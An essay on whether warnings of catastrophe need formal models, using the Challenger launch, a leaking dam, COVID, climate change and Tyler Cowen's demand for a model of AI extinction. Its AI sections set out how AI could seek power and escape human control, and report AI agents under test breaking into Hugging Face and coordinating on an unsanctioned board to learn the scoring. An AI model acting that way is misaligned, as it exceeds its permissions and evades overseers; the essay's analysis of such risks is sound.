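# Whether a warning of catastrophe needs a formal model before it is taken seriously

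## Formal models, qualitative arguments and what it means to take a warning seriously

Some people who warn of a catastrophe offer equations or a computer simulation, while others explain in words how the disaster would come about. Experts and institutions cannot examine every warning they receive, and one way to choose among them is to set aside those that come without a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen has demanded such a model from those who say that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. A model is easier to check than a verbal explanation, but requiring one can lead people to dismiss a real danger that nobody has yet worked out how to model.

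On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the US Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). The boosters' joints relied on rubber seals called O-rings. On the coldest previous flight, the seals had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and soot had blown past one of them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber is hard and slow to close a gap. Someone on the conference call asked him to quantify his concern. "I had no data to quantify it," he later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Another participant pointed out that a flight launched at 75 °F had also leaked soot, and Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. After a half-hour break, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation.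 Challenger launched, a seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

A qualitative argument makes its case in words, from mechanism, precedent or analogy, without a calculation that yields the conclusion. Boisjoly's argument used all three: the stiff rubber, the earlier cold flight and the brick. He did not have a formal model, which is a set of assumptions written in mathematics or code, with rules for deriving conclusions from them. A formal model of the joint would have used the temperature to calculate, for instance, the chance that the ring would seal in time. A qualitative argument can still draw on calculations. By that evening, the engineers had calculated how cold the rings would be and had some bench tests, but they had no calculation that led from those figures to "do not launch".

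### From a story to a tested model

Most warnings lie somewhere between pure narrative and a well-tested model. To illustrate the steps between them, suppose a forty-year-old earth dam stands above a town. The caretaker reports that the water seeping out at the foot of the dam has turned cloudy, and he thinks the dam is washing away from the inside.

The caretaker's story includes a mechanism, which engineers call internal erosion, or piping. Water moving through the bank carries off grains of soil and leaves a tunnel. But a listener cannot yet tell what would count against the claim. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019), a manual chapter from a US agency that manages federal dams, gives "piping through the embankment" as an example of insufficient detail. Engineers have to write out the whole sequence from the trigger to the breach, then list the facts that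 make it more or less likely.

The next step is therefore a numbered list of premises. The Bureau of Reclamation divides one form of piping into seven yes-or-no questions, and for the invented dam they become these claims:

1. A continuous path of fine, uniform sand runs beneath the dam.
2. The seepage comes out at a point with no filter to hold the soil back.
3. The water pressure falls steeply enough there to start moving grains.
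4. The soil above the growing tunnel holds up as a roof.
5. Enough water flows to extend the tunnel back to the reservoir.
6. Nobody detects the erosion and stops it in time.
7. The reservoir escapes through the breach.

With such a list, a sceptic can say which claim he rejects, and a drilling crew knows what to look for. FERC (2020), the US regulator of non-federal hydropower dams, tells engineers that the list can move their judgement in either direction. If one step is extremely remote, the entire failure is remote. But writing out every step may also show that several are likely, and that a failure which had seemed far-fetched is credible.

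Putting a probability on each premise turns the list into an event tree, a branching diagram that dam engineers commonly use to estimate the chance of failure (Bureau of Reclamation, *Event Trees*, 2019). Suppose the engineers settle on 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 for a season of high water, where each figure is the probability of a step if all the earlier ones have occurred. The product is about 0.007, or one chance in 137. Even rough numbers help, because readers disagree about what "unlikely" means. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. People who saw numbers interpreted them more closely to the way a standard scheme prescribes. The experiment tested whether readers understood the probability the writer meant, not whether that probability was right.

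Strictly speaking, the event tree is already a formal model, since its conclusion follows from the stated inputs by multiplication. But people who ask for a model usually want equations that describe the mechanism itself.

A highly simplified model shows how the leak could grow. It treats the leak as a straight round hole of radius r. The water drags on the wall of the hole with a stress τ = ρgir/2, where ρg is the weight of a cubic metre of water and i is the gradient, the height of water pressure lost per metre of hole. The soil can resist a stress of τc, and above that it wears away in proportion to the excess, so that dr/dt = k(τ − τc). The hole therefore grows only if it is wider than a critical radius of 2τc/(ρgi), and it grows faster as it widens. Nothing in the caretaker's story suggested such a threshold. For soil that resists 5 pascals and a gradient of 0.2, the critical radius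 is about 5 millimetres. If the reservoir rises until the gradient doubles, the critical radius halves, and a leak with a 4-millimetre radius that had been harmless for forty years starts to grow at an increasing rate.

Formal models are deliberately unrealistic. The economist Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes a physical toy model built by the meteorologist Dave Fultz, a dish-pan of water on a slowly rotating turntable with a heating element around the rim. It had no oceans or mountains, but it produced a steady flow like the trade winds, shifting eddies like storms, and a fast ribbon like the jet stream. This showed that a rotating fluid with a temperature difference was enough to produce the basic pattern of weather.

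To turn the toy model into one fitted to data, the dam's engineers would add the actual layers of soil and adjust k and τc until the calculation reproduced thirty years of seepage readings. A good fit is some evidence, but a model with enough adjustable quantities can match almost any record for the wrong reasons. So the engineers would finally test the model on new data. Before the spring filling, they would write down how much seepage they expect at each water level, and then measure the actual seepage.

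This last step is limited for catastrophes. Engineers can test a model of seepage only at water levels the dam has survived, but most dam failures happen when the water reaches a level for the first time. In a worked example from the Bureau of Reclamation, the reservoir has never come within 9 feet of its full level. Thiokol's engineers similarly had no flight data below 53 °F.

### What a model adds and what it cannot supply

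Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model. That model is implicit, so its assumptions are hidden and nobody has tested its consistency. In his view, the choice is whether to write it down. A written model lets other people replicate the result, change an assumption and see what happens, and find out which uncertainties matter most.

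In evolutionary biology, formal models have exposed hidden assumptions and faulty inferences in verbal arguments. William Hamilton suggested that altruism could evolve if animals interacted mainly with relatives, and that staying close to the birthplace would make such encounters more common. For a long time biologists assumed that staying close was enough. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes how a simple mathematical model by Taylor showed otherwise. Neighbours who are relatives also compete with one another, and in the model this competition exactly cancels the benefit. The verbal argument had relied on an unnoticed assumption about competition. The paper also describes an argument whose conclusion did not follow. Researchers had proposed that female stalk-eyed flies prefer males with long eyestalks because those males carry a particular gene. A model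 showed that under this explanation choosy females would do worse than indifferent ones, so the preference would not evolve.

A model can also weaken a claim without refuting it. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in words that a poor country could stay poor because no factory would be profitable unless many others opened at the same time. In the formal version that Krugman presents, this happens only if modern firms must pay a wage premium of intermediate size. If the premium is low the country always industrialises, and if it is high the country never does. The argument had sounded as though it must be true, but the model showed only that it might be, depending on the premium, which gave economists a reason to measure it. The toy model of the dam likewise gives a reason to measure the width of the leak.

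The other standard reason for wanting a model is that it can make predictions that might fail. This is a good reason as long as nobody expects the predictions to be too specific. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without giving their time or place. Someone who will listen to a warning only if it includes a date is asking for something that many sound models do not provide.

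A formal model can still have false inputs. The event tree's answer of one chance in 137 came from seven numbers. If an engineer changes the third from 0.2 to 0.02, the answer becomes one in about 1,370, and the arithmetic is just as correct. Unless somebody measures the pressure at the foot of the dam, choosing between the two answers is a matter of opinion. Servedio and colleagues argue that a model in their own field has no biological meaning if data or observation cannot support its central assumptions. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) states that numerical risk estimates should not be the sole basis for a decision about a dam, and that the reasons behind an estimate matter as much as the estimate. A model with arbitrary inputs proves nothing about the world, and it can do harm if its precise figure persuades people to skip the drilling.

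### Investigating, preparing and restricting

Taking a warning seriously can mean responding in one of three ways. The dam's owner can investigate the warning by drilling into the bank and measuring the water pressure. He can prepare for the danger with sirens and an evacuation plan. Or he can restrict the activity that causes the danger by lowering the reservoir, which leaves farmers short of water.

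These measures differ widely in cost, and a sensible owner asks for stronger evidence before taking the more expensive ones. The usual test is the cost-loss threshold, which says a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. A cloudy seep and a plausible mechanism easily justify a week of drilling. They may also justify sirens, which would be useful if the dam failed for some other reason. It is much less clear whether they justify leaving the farmers short of water for a summer, and drilling is the natural way to find out.

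The Bureau of Reclamation makes a similar distinction in its guidelines by rating confidence separately from risk. When the estimated risk is high but confidence in the estimate is low, the Bureau suggests collecting data, performing studies and evaluating the risk again. When both are high, the suggested actions include interim measures to reduce the risk, and the likely outcomes include restricting the reservoir or modifying the dam. When both are low, the response may be more study or no action. A weak or missing model therefore lowers confidence and changes the response, but it does not justify dismissing the warning.

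Investigating first and restricting later is possible only when there is time. Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the O-rings sprang back, and on the night before the launch no investigation could have finished by morning. The only option left was a mild restriction, delaying the launch. Yet the standard of evidence for a delay went up. Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident about that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, since five of the seals did not fail. An argument that the seals were certain to fail would have been wrong, even though the launch was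 far too dangerous.

### The four outcomes of a screen

A screen is any rule or habit that an expert or institution uses to decide which warnings to examine. "Show me a formal model" is a screen, and so is "show me the steps". Like a medical test, a screen can be right or wrong both when it passes a warning and when it rejects one.

| | Warning admitted | Warning kept out |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Real danger admitted | Real danger missed (a missed warning) |
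| The danger is not real | False alarm admitted | False alarm kept out |

A false alarm, in the full sense, is a warning that people acted on, about a danger that did not occur and would not have occurred if they had done nothing. The last condition is needed because, if the owner lowers the reservoir and the dam stands, the dam may have been sound all along or the lower water may have saved it. In the bottom right-hand corner of the table nobody acts, so "false alarm" there means a warning that would have been a false alarm if people had acted on it.

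Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 warnings arrive and 10 of them are of real dangers. A lenient screen, which requires a warning only to set out its steps, might admit 9 of the 10 real ones and 40 of the 90 others. A strict screen, which requires a tested model, might admit 4 of the real ones and 5 of the others. The strict screen would spare the institution 35 pointless inquiries but miss 5 more real dangers. The pattern is general, because some real dangers arrive without a model and some imaginary ones arrive with a good one, so a stricter screen removes warnings of both kinds. The value of a model as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a warning comes with a model if the danger is real, divided by that probability if the danger is not real. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the strictness of the screen cannot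 do. Since some of the three responses are more burdensome than others, an institution can reasonably use the lenient screen to decide what to investigate and the strict one to decide what to restrict.

Krugman describes the same exchange in the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps drew on second- or third-hand travellers' reports, and showed Timbuktu and the River Niger as well as regions of men with mouths in their stomachs. Mapmakers then raised their standards and included only places that reliable observers with instruments had visited. By the eighteenth century maps showed the coastline very accurately, but the interior was empty because the real cities and rivers had been removed along with the mythical men.

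Krugman thinks something similar happened in his own field. Rosenstein-Rodan's argument depended on economies of scale, and until the 1970s economists did not know how to include those in a model of a whole economy. Students of Krugman's generation looked at the older books and asked, "Where were the models?" The profession had set the idea aside without refuting it. When economists published a formal version in 1989, its core took, by Krugman's count, three pages, two equations and one diagram. The model had been missing because economists lacked a technique, so its absence did not show whether the idea was true.

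Krugman still believes that the insistence on models was basically right, and that progress may require a temporary loss of knowledge. That is a reasonable position for maps and economic theory, because explorers did eventually map the interior, and the rivers were still there. But if a dam is failing, the town below it may be flooded before anyone develops the technique to model the failure.

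## AI extinction: Tyler Cowen's demand for a mathematical model

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies warn that the technology could kill everyone. They argue mostly in words. Companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at planning, programming and persuasion, and nobody has a reliable way of giving such a system the goals its makers intend. A system with different goals would have a reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal, and it might succeed if it were capable enough.

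Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to this argument on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. He had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. After some twenty years of serious discussion, he said, "there isn't a single model done". A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, reproduces his words, and his argument comes to this:

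1. For about twenty years, people have argued seriously that AI could end the world.
2. In that time nobody has produced a mathematical model of how it would happen.
3. Fears about COVID and climate change did come with models. Anyone could inspect their assumptions, and researchers tested them against data.
4. Science works by examining models in this way.
5. People who fear AI should therefore produce models and join the scientific debate.

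Cowen did not claim that the lack of a model proves that AI is safe, and he said, "I don't think any idea should be dismissed". His objection was partly political. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. That is a reason to demand strong evidence before restricting AI, but not before investigating the danger.

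In Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective (Ep. 266)* (2025), Cowen made a slightly different demand, telling a listener that worried people should put their arguments through peer review and build a literature. He said that neither market prices nor most superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) supported them, and concluded, "Burden of proof is on them". He had offered to referee papers for free, and he suspected that some leading figures avoided scrutiny because they were insecure about their arguments.

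Peer review is an easier requirement than a mathematical model, since journals also review arguments made in words. Cowen was wrong to suggest that the worriers refuse peer review altogether. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading peer-reviewed conference in machine learning, accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, which sets out in words how trained systems could come to seek power. But he was right that much of the debate takes place in blog posts.

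### The comparison with COVID and climate change

Doctors gave the first warnings of COVID without a model. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan, told former classmates in a chat group that seven people from a seafood market had an illness like SARS.

Epidemiologists already had a general theory, published by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, in which an epidemic grows as long as each case infects more than one other person. But its equations could not give the size of an outbreak without data on actual cases. On 17 January 2020 a team at Imperial College London published a short calculation of the size of the Wuhan outbreak, based on three travellers from the city who had fallen ill abroad. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people, and the team assumed that a case would remain detectable for ten days. The chance that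 any one case would turn up in another country was therefore 3,300 × 10 / 19 million, or about 1 in 576, so three such cases implied roughly 1,700 in the city, where the authorities had confirmed fewer than 50.

That calculation was valuable, but it came eighteen days after Li's message. An official who refused to look into pneumonia cases until someone produced a model would also have delayed the model.

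Climate change is a much better example for Cowen. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth's surface by 5 or 6 °C. He balanced the heat that each band of latitude receives against the heat it loses, using measurements of how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat. Modern estimates centre on about 3 °C. Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, and he later wrote that a warmer climate would be pleasant. Scientists began to describe the warming as a danger only decades after he built his model.

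Arrhenius could do this because physicists had already measured the quantities he needed. Nobody has a comparable law relating how a company trains an AI system to the goals the system ends up with. We would therefore expect to lack a good model today even if the danger were real, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. Cowen's strongest point is that twenty years have passed without a model, because failure after a long and determined effort would be stronger evidence than failure after a short one. But few people with the relevant training spent those years trying.

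The models Cowen mentions also cover only part of each danger. Epidemiologists in 2020 could calculate infections, but they had to make assumptions about how people would behave. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but no one can calculate whether a government will order one, and people still take nuclear war seriously. Even a field with many models can leave an important question open. Cowen said on Conversations with Tyler that climate research strongly supports the claim that the world is warming but gives much weaker support to the claim that the costs are rising. On a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane called research on climate change's economic effects a century from now "extraordinarily low quality", because such things are very hard to know.

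### Whether a model was possible, and what it would be worth

One reply to Cowen imagines someone warning, ten million years ago, that the descendants of certain apes might one day threaten the descendants of the giant ground sloths. A sceptic asks for a mathematical model tested against data. The apes lived on another continent, a sloth could crush one in a fight, and no trend showed apes killing more sloths each century. The person warning could only have told speculative stories in which the apes' descendants invented weapons. Yet humans did spread to the Americas, and the ground sloths there then died out.

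The analogy shows that some real dangers cannot be modelled in advance, but it gives no reason to think that AI is a real danger. Somebody could have told an equally inventive story about parrots or otters, and it would have been false. A listener who accepted every such story would have been right about the apes and wrong about nearly everything else, so he would still need some way to judge which stories are better.

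Another commenter in *Tyler Cowen's challenge* replied that modelling AI now would be worse than useless, because nobody knows which technical paths lead to human-level AI or what preferences such a system would have. Equations would only disguise this ignorance. The commenter called this "pretense of knowledge", an expression the economist Friedrich Hayek used in his Nobel lecture.

The worry has some basis, because a modeller who chooses the inputs and the shape of a curve can often get the answer he expected. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model of when AI would transform the economy, with a median of about 2050. Two years later she changed several inputs and moved the median to about 2040.

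The choice of curve can matter even more. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, drew on a forecast of how quickly AI systems would manage longer tasks. In one version, each doubling of the task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, the one after that 4.86, and the infinite series takes 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months in total. The task length therefore becomes infinite after five years whether the systems began with tasks of one hour or one second, so the forecast barely depends on the present state of the technology.

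A critic writing as titotal found this and other faults in the forecast, and Cowen linked to the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". He took it as an argument for peer review before publication. The critique also supports his original demand for a model, since titotal could find the fault only because the forecasters had written their assumptions down.

Some of the people who replied to Cowen therefore wanted more modelling, particularly of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People making verbal arguments often assume that such a process would grow explosively. This happens in the computer game Factorio, where mining machines dig up the materials for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something a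 computer can run, can also improve itself by compiling its own code, but the gains from each round are slight and soon shrink.

A small equation expresses the difference. Let A be the research ability of the AI systems, and suppose they do all the research themselves, so that dA/dt = kAᵖ. The exponent p reflects both that better systems do more research and that the remaining discoveries may be harder to make. The table starts with A at 1 and sets k to 0.5 a year.

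| Exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 3 years | A after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 16 | infinite |

An infinite value means the equation no longer describes anything real, since at some point the systems would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. The early figures are more useful. After one year the three cases differ by at most 14%, which would be hard to measure, and two years later one of them is far ahead of the others. So a government that waits for clear evidence of an explosion may have little time left once it has that evidence. A sceptic can reply that, in the same table, fast progress in the first year is compatible with a process that never explodes, so both sides have reason to measure p.

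Even a perfect measurement of p would not show that AI is dangerous. The equation describes how fast a system improves, and a system could improve very quickly without harming anyone. Cotra's model and several models of economic growth under AI have the same limit, since they end with a transformed economy and do not cover whether people survive it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Several critics ask for less than a mathematical model. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For extinction, the exposure is obvious, since it includes every human life. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to identify a hazard.

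The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had been more specific in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that plan, understand their situation strategically and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research, engineering and persuasion. He gave six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
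|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that reliably avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
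| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost their prospects.

This is an event tree like the one for the leaking dam, and it existed before Cowen said that there were no models. It does not meet his standard, though, because nobody has tested it against data. Carlsmith also did not derive the danger from anything more basic. He put in six judgements, and multiplying them shows only what they jointly imply. When reviewers of the report substituted their own judgements, the results differed by a factor of nearly four million, from 0.00002% for the philosopher David Thorstad to at least 77% for Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

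A commenter in *Tyler Cowen's challenge* raised a different problem, that the argument is conjunctive. Every premise must hold for the catastrophe to happen, so each additional uncertain step lowers the estimated probability. If AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes, a probability tree that covers only one underestimates the risk. Two independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined chance of almost 10%. But leaving out a doubtful step makes the estimate too high.

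Even so, Carlsmith's list, like the one for the dam, gives a sceptic particular premises to reject. People can also test verbal arguments through objections and answers, without any mathematics. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anybody. He now counts his objections from that time among those that first come to mind and already have well-known answers, and he asks readers who rely on such objections to respond to those answers. But even a long exchange of this kind does not produce a number, and Gowers says that he is far too uncertain to recommend a particular position.

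### Models from economics

One person built a simulation for Cowen. As the builder describes it in *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, the alignment of AI systems (how well their goals match what people want) rises at first, then falls rapidly once the systems' skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. The simulation derives a danger, since nobody enters the probability of the collapse by hand. But the collapse depends on assuming that deception will outgrow oversight, which is a large part of what sceptics dispute. Cowen and the builder agreed that the simulation was "cool, but not actual evidence".

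The Stanford economist Charles Jones has published the most developed economic models of the subject. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he takes a risk of extinction as given, rather than deriving it, and asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

In the simplest version, a society uses advanced AI for T years and then stops. While it does so, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everybody dies. Starting from a consumption of c₀, the society chooses T to maximise

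e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where the first factor is the chance of surviving and u is the wellbeing that people get from their consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as v(c) < g/δ. Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. As people become richer, v rises. An extra purchase then matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying.

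With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, the society should stop when v reaches 10. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, this takes 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly, with a curvature parameter of 2 instead of 1, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the society should never start.

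Verbal debates rarely mention how quickly people tire of extra consumption, but here it changes the answer from 40 years to under five. Jones also shows that people should accept far more risk if AI would save lives by curing diseases, because they would then be weighing lives against lives. None of this is evidence about δ, so someone who thinks the annual risk is one in a million can agree with every equation and keep building AI.

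In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turns from stopping AI to paying for safety. American regulators value a reduction in risk that saves one life on average at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of the country's output per head. In his model, the risk δ(x) falls as spending x rises. People should keep spending until the last dollar buys one dollar's worth of safety, which happens when −δ′(x) × V = 1, where V is the value of a life. In most versions he examined, the United States should spend at least 1% of its output every year, even if it ignores future generations. Jones compares this with COVID, when the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

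The initial risk and the effectiveness of the spending are again inputs. Jones shows that economists can model the decision without first having a model of the catastrophe. But people who doubt that the risk is large enough to include will find no reason in his work to change their minds.

### Probabilities without a method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not use estimates of the probability of AI extinction at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three sources for a forecast: past cases, theory and personal judgement. An insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer calculates the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and observations. Forecasts of human extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past cases to count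 and no accepted theory to calculate from.

Superforecasters have good records of forecasting by personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such records reveal little about skill with rare events. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for a forecast of an event that does not happen is the square of the probability given. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, and the event does not occur, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Although the forecasts differ by a factor of 100, the difference in penalty is too small to notice among the scores from ordinary questions.

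Published estimates vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a larger group that included superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by the end of this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that we can learn little about the world from the numbers. Part of the gap arises because the first question covered an extra century and included catastrophes with survivors, but these differences probably do not account for a factor of eighty.

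A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do, and some decisions do not require a precise estimate. Suppose the United States could spend $1 billion on testing AI systems, and that this would remove one hundredth of the danger. At $10 million a life, the deaths of its roughly 330 million inhabitants would be a loss of about $3.3 quadrillion. The testing would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above about 0.003%, the cost-loss threshold. Both figures in the newspaper are far above this, so a minister would not have to choose between them. Halting AI development would cost vastly more, so the same reasoning does not settle that decision as easily.

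Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that 0.38% has no better foundation than Thorstad's 0.00002%, which lies below the threshold. The hundredth is also a guess. Gowers similarly calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, but nobody can yet show that a particular research programme would achieve such a cut. The case for testing therefore depends on whether the verbal argument is good enough to rule out the very small numbers. The objection has more force against using such probabilities to justify heavy restrictions, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main target. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of estimates that reasonable people can reject.

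### Incidents as evidence

Since 2023 another kind of evidence has appeared. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Gowers began writing about extinction before he read about the incident in detail, and he mentions its "more disturbing aspects" among his reasons for starting again.

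An incident like this bears on Carlsmith's fourth premise because it shows that agents can combine to do serious things nobody asked of them, although the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. It provides much less evidence about the fifth premise, because people discovered the attack and contained it. Such an incident would be likely if AI were on the way to escaping human control, but also fairly likely if AI agents were merely unreliable software with access to powerful tools. It should therefore raise confidence in the warning moderately.

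Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that companies can still switch off a system that misbehaves, but that some experts worry that future systems may resist. They quote Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thinks that an AI killing millions is very far away and worries more about viruses. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes a position between these. It ridicules AI researchers for putting probabilities on extinction without a framework for doing so, but accepts that AI systems often do things their makers did not intend. These two points are consistent, because an observation can justify an inquiry before anyone knows how to turn it into a probability.

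### Cowen's position in 2026

In August 2026 Cowen pressed the point about markets. The journalist Tom Chivers had explained that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone, and that betting against shares made no sense in either case. *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, recommends put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. A worried person could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keep the rest of their money in shares. Cowen argues that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the options would pay out before anybody died. He suspects that worried people don't buy them because they sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all".

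The options pay only if the catastrophe arrives slowly, share prices fall first, and the owner has time to enjoy the money. A person who expects a sudden disaster after a boom can consistently decline the bet. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. The argument is also about how sincerely people hold a belief, and sincere people are often wrong. Market prices would be better evidence, although an investor has little reason to bet on an event after which nobody can collect.

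A month earlier, Cowen had signed a warning himself. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists him among the signatories of "We Must Act Now", a statement that economists organised in July. Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* reproduces the text, which begins by saying that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. The statement offers no model. The METR researcher Tom Cunningham says "We are driving in the fog" in the organisers' press release, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

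In *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, Kling (2026) asked how Cowen could have signed the statement. Cochrane objected to the whole statement, telling the Cato Institute that there is no need to act before the effects appear because "one can react to these things in real time if and when they occur". That may well be true of unemployment, which a government can observe and respond to.

Cowen still does not support the extinction warning. The statement he signed names job losses as a risk and does not mention extinction. In March 2026 he had argued in The Free Press against government efforts to slow AI, on the ground that America's enemies would not slow down, and in May he told an audience in New York that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). But he did sign a call to investigate and prepare for a huge economic disruption that nobody has modelled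 with any confidence, based on an argument made in four sentences of prose.

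## The 2008 financial crisis: warnings outside the accepted models

Economists themselves received warnings that had no formal model behind them in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. American lenders had given millions of mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Banks packaged these loans into securities, which investors around the world bought with borrowed money. House prices peaked in 2006 and eventually fell by about a third. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks almost stopped lending to one another, and US unemployment reached 10% the following year.

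Most professional forecasters had not expected the crisis, but the economists Raghuram Rajan and Nouriel Roubini had warned expert audiences. Rajan was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy for risks, and Roubini was at New York University.

### Rajan's argument about pay and hidden risk

In August 2005 central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the US Federal Reserve. One speaker, Rajan (2005, in *The Greenspan Era*), argued that recent changes in finance had made people better off but might also have raised the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown", though he thought that probability was still small.

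His argument began with how financial managers were paid. In the 1950s and 1960s bank managers were cautious because their salaries were largely fixed and they knew that bad loans might lead depositors to rush to withdraw their money. By 2005 investment managers handled much of the public's savings. They gained much more from beating their rivals than they lost from falling behind, because successful funds attracted many new customers while poor ones lost their old customers slowly.

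Such a manager has a reason to take risks that his investors cannot see. Rajan's example was a guarantee against a borrower's default. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager guarantees $100 million of debt for a fee of $2 million a year, and that the borrower has a 3% chance each year of defaulting and repaying nothing. The expected loss of $3 million a year exceeds the fee, so the guarantee is a bad deal for the investors. But the chance of ten years without a default is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so about three in four such managers would look skilful for a decade.

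Managers also have a reason to copy one another, since a manager who does what his rivals do won't fall behind them. If fifty managers guarantee fifty unrelated borrowers, one or two will default in a typical year, and the financial system can absorb the loss. If all fifty guarantee debts that depend on house prices, they lose nothing in most years, but they all lose money at the same time when house prices fall.

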